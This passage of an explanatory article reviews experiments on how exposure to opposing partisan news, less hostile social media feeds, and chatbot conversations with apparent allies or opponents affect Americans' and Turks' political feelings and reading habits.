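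Levy found no such backlash. Two months after the offer, the slant of the pages people had seen made no detectable difference to their political opinions, though it slightly affected their feelings. The gap in warmth toward the two parties was 0.58 degrees smaller among people offered opposing outlets than among those offered like-minded ones, and Levy estimates the effect at 0.96 degrees for those who followed the pages. By comparison, this gap grew by 4 to 11 degrees in the United States from 1996 to 2016, depending on which survey samples are counted. The clearest change was that people found it easier to see things from the other party's point of view. Levy suggests that they learned some of the other side's reasons but did not find them important enough to change their minds.

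The homepage experiment had little effect on people's political beliefs. Its main effect, according to the Illinois News Bureau, was that people who saw more of either partisan outlet came to trust the mainstream press less.

The Fox News viewers changed their beliefs mostly about matters that CNN covered and Fox did not. They became less likely to think that Trump's campaign was taking serious precautions against COVID-19 at its rallies, and more likely to support voting by mail. They rated Trump about 3 degrees lower on the thermometer. They also became more doubtful that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad, although they trusted CNN no more than before. But their votes in the 2020 election did not change, and the Columbia Journalism Review reports that their party loyalties and their attitudes to race, climate change and policing did not change either.

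In Türkiye, both kinds of outlet persuaded some people. The table shows how participants differed after seven months from similar people who were not given an outlet.

| | Government supporters given an anti-government outlet | Government opponents given a pro-government outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Liking for the ruling party (1 to 5) | −0.14 | +0.19 |
| Would vote for the ruling party | −6 points | +5 points |
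| Liking for opposition parties (1 to 5) | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Would vote for an opposition party | 0 points | −6 points |

The negative figures are less certain than the positive ones, since chance alone would produce differences that large 5% to 10% of the time. The pro-government outlets were more persuasive overall. Bowles and colleagues say this was partly because the outlets covered a wider range of subjects, which participants found more entertaining, and partly because they mixed some critical stories with favourable ones.

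Hearing the other side may not have left these participants better informed. People given a pro-government outlet became more satisfied with how democracy works in Türkiye, but were no more likely to think they could speak freely or hold politicians to account. Those with weaker political views became less supportive of democratic principles, including that the president must obey the law. When one side controls most of the news, encouraging its opponents to read more of it may mainly help the people in power.

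### After the payments stop

Two months after the payments ended, the Fox News viewers had almost completely returned to their old viewing habits and opinions. Broockman and Kalla argue that a favourite channel continually renews its viewers' partisan beliefs, so the effects of a month of other news fade once they switch back.

Changes to people's homepages and the Facebook pages they followed had longer-lasting effects. Levy's participants gradually lost interest in the outlets he had offered, but the slant of the news they read was still different after 12 weeks. Fewer people were sharing their browsing data by then, however. In the homepage experiment, the changes in reading lasted at least eight weeks. A followed page keeps delivering articles until the person removes it, whereas a television viewer has to choose CNN again every evening. The same inertia keeps people with one-sided news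 pages they never deliberately chose. Guess suggests in Princeton University's *Consuming online partisan news leads to distrust in the media* (2021) that social platforms and public broadcasters could use such defaults to direct people to reliable, nonpartisan sources.

Bowles and colleagues ran the longest follow-up. They surveyed participants again in May 2023, at least a year after the incentives had ended, though only about 45% responded. People given an anti-government outlet still read more anti-government news and less pro-government news than the comparison group. Those given a pro-government outlet read no more pro-government news overall, but they were 17 percentage points more likely to read their assigned outlet often. Twitter records, available for a small share of participants, support these answers. Several months after the experiment, people assigned an outlet were still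 22 to 25 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to follow it.

Their changes in opinion did not all last. Government opponents who had received a pro-government outlet still liked the ruling party more, by 0.20 points, and were still 5 percentage points more likely to vote for it. Government supporters who had received an anti-government outlet kept reading such news but lost most of their change in opinion. A lasting reading habit does not guarantee a lasting change in opinion, although the Fox News viewers lost both together.

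### Why the results differ

These experiments differ in who took part. Of the 979,000 people who saw Levy's advertisements, fewer than 4% completed his first survey, and only about half of those offered opposing outlets followed one. Levy told the American Economic Association that he had not forced anyone to read anything, so a conservative who gets angry at MSNBC could ignore the offer. Bail and colleagues paid people to keep reading, so their experiment may have included people who would normally have avoided the messages and who reacted badly to them. Broockman and Kalla randomly assigned payments only among people who had already agreed to watch CNN for money, so their results may not apply to a Fox News viewer who would refuse.

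Paying people to read opposing news does not by itself produce a backlash. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* (Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak, 2022) tested this under conditions where a backlash should be especially likely. The researchers recruited 958 Americans and for 12 days paid liberals to read very conservative sites, such as Breitbart, and conservatives to read very left-wing ones, such as Mother Jones. Participants did not become more extreme in their views on five issues, including immigration and gun control, or more hostile to the other party. Some became slightly more hostile to people who disagreed with them on particular issues, but this result disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

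The length of the experiment may matter too. After four months in Türkiye, government opponents who had received a pro-government outlet liked the ruling party less than the comparison group did, but after seven months they liked it more. If Bowles and colleagues had stopped at four months, they would have reported a backlash. They would also have reported that people felt warmer towards supporters of the other side, which was no longer true at seven. However, the Fox News viewers changed their opinions within a month, so length cannot explain all the differences. They may have changed sooner because they watched about 23 hours of CNN in that time.

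The content people saw probably matters most. CNN gave the Fox News viewers facts they had not heard, such as how much higher infection rates were in the United States than in other countries, which Fox had barely mentioned. CNN gave little attention to the agreements Trump had helped arrange between Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so its regular viewers would presumably have learned something from Fox. The woman who supports rent control may likewise learn more from an article reporting figures she has never seen than from one repeating arguments she already knows.

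The Twitter account, by contrast, reposted politicians and commentators. Levy thinks that opposing opinion leaders upset people more than opposing news outlets do, and Bail and colleagues note that such leaders hold more extreme positions than ordinary voters. But Bail and colleagues could not rule out that Republicans were instead reacting to seeing more politics of any kind, or to seeing more women and members of ethnic minorities among the people the liberal account reposted.

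### Taking hostility out of the feed

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether hostile content affects people's feelings by changing the amount of it in their feeds and leaving the rest alone. They ran the experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2024. The 1,256 American participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

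The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers left all feeds unchanged for the first three. They then moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds, which cut the number those participants saw by 91%. In a parallel experiment, they added about 11 hostile posts a day to some participants' feeds, choosing posts that fitted each person's politics. Comparison groups kept their usual feeds.

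People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group, and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each is about as large as three years of change in American partisan feeling, but the estimates are imprecise, and the plausible range for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also felt about 5 points less angry and about 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale as they scrolled, but these differences were gone by the final survey. Nearly three-quarters of participants did not notice that the extension had affected their experience.

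Participants in this experiment felt warmer towards opponents without having to read opposing arguments. Hostile posts from their own side also contributed to the colder feelings in the second group, so people can come to dislike opponents without hearing from them. Unlike the blocking of opponents described earlier, the filter moved posts down based on their content, and it did so for hostile posts from either party. It may still have moved down some arguments along with the insults, since one of its eight features was the biased evaluation of disputed facts. The final survey measured feelings a day after the experiment ended, so the study doesn't show how long the change lasted or whether a calmer feed makes people more willing to read the other side.

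### Opponents who agree and allies who do not

People usually expect members of the other party to disagree with them, so an opponent who does may teach them nothing new about the party. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations work better when they break this expectation. Party and opinion tend to go together in real life, so it is hard to tell which one people are reacting to. Kim and colleagues separated the two by using a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they could assign any combination of party and opinion.

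In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and explained their position. A chatbot then played a member of their own party or the other party and either agreed or disagreed with them over up to four exchanges. Kim and colleagues used the most familiar case, agreement from a member of the same party, as the baseline. The table shows how the other conversations changed people's feelings relative to that baseline.

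| Chatbot's role | Warmth towards own party | Warmth towards other party | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally who disagrees | −2.28 | No clear change | −3.12 |
| Opponent who agrees | −1.03 | +4.27 | −5.29 |
| Opponent who disagrees | No clear change | +2.28 | −3.02 |

The chatbot opponent who agreed with people did the most to narrow the gap between their feelings towards the two parties, mainly by making them warmer towards the other party. The ally who disagreed made people cooler towards their own party. The opponent who disagreed also seemed to narrow the gap, but that effect disappeared when Kim and colleagues looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. They suspect that the chatbot's politeness, which their instructions required, explains part of the result.

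People also came to think the parties were closer together on the issue they had discussed. The perceived gap shrank by about 9% after a conversation with an ally who disagreed and by 19% after one with an opponent who agreed. None of the conversations changed people's own position. Only a partner who disagreed, whether ally or opponent, could have given people reason to doubt that position. The opponent who agreed instead challenged the belief that members of the other party all think alike.

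Participants found the conversations that broke their expectations less satisfying than the predictable ones, although the discussions were as good or better by Kim and colleagues' objective measures of quality. When the researchers questioned 1,627 of the participants again at least four weeks later, almost all the differences had disappeared, except that people who had talked to a disagreeing ally still thought their own party was further from them on the issue.
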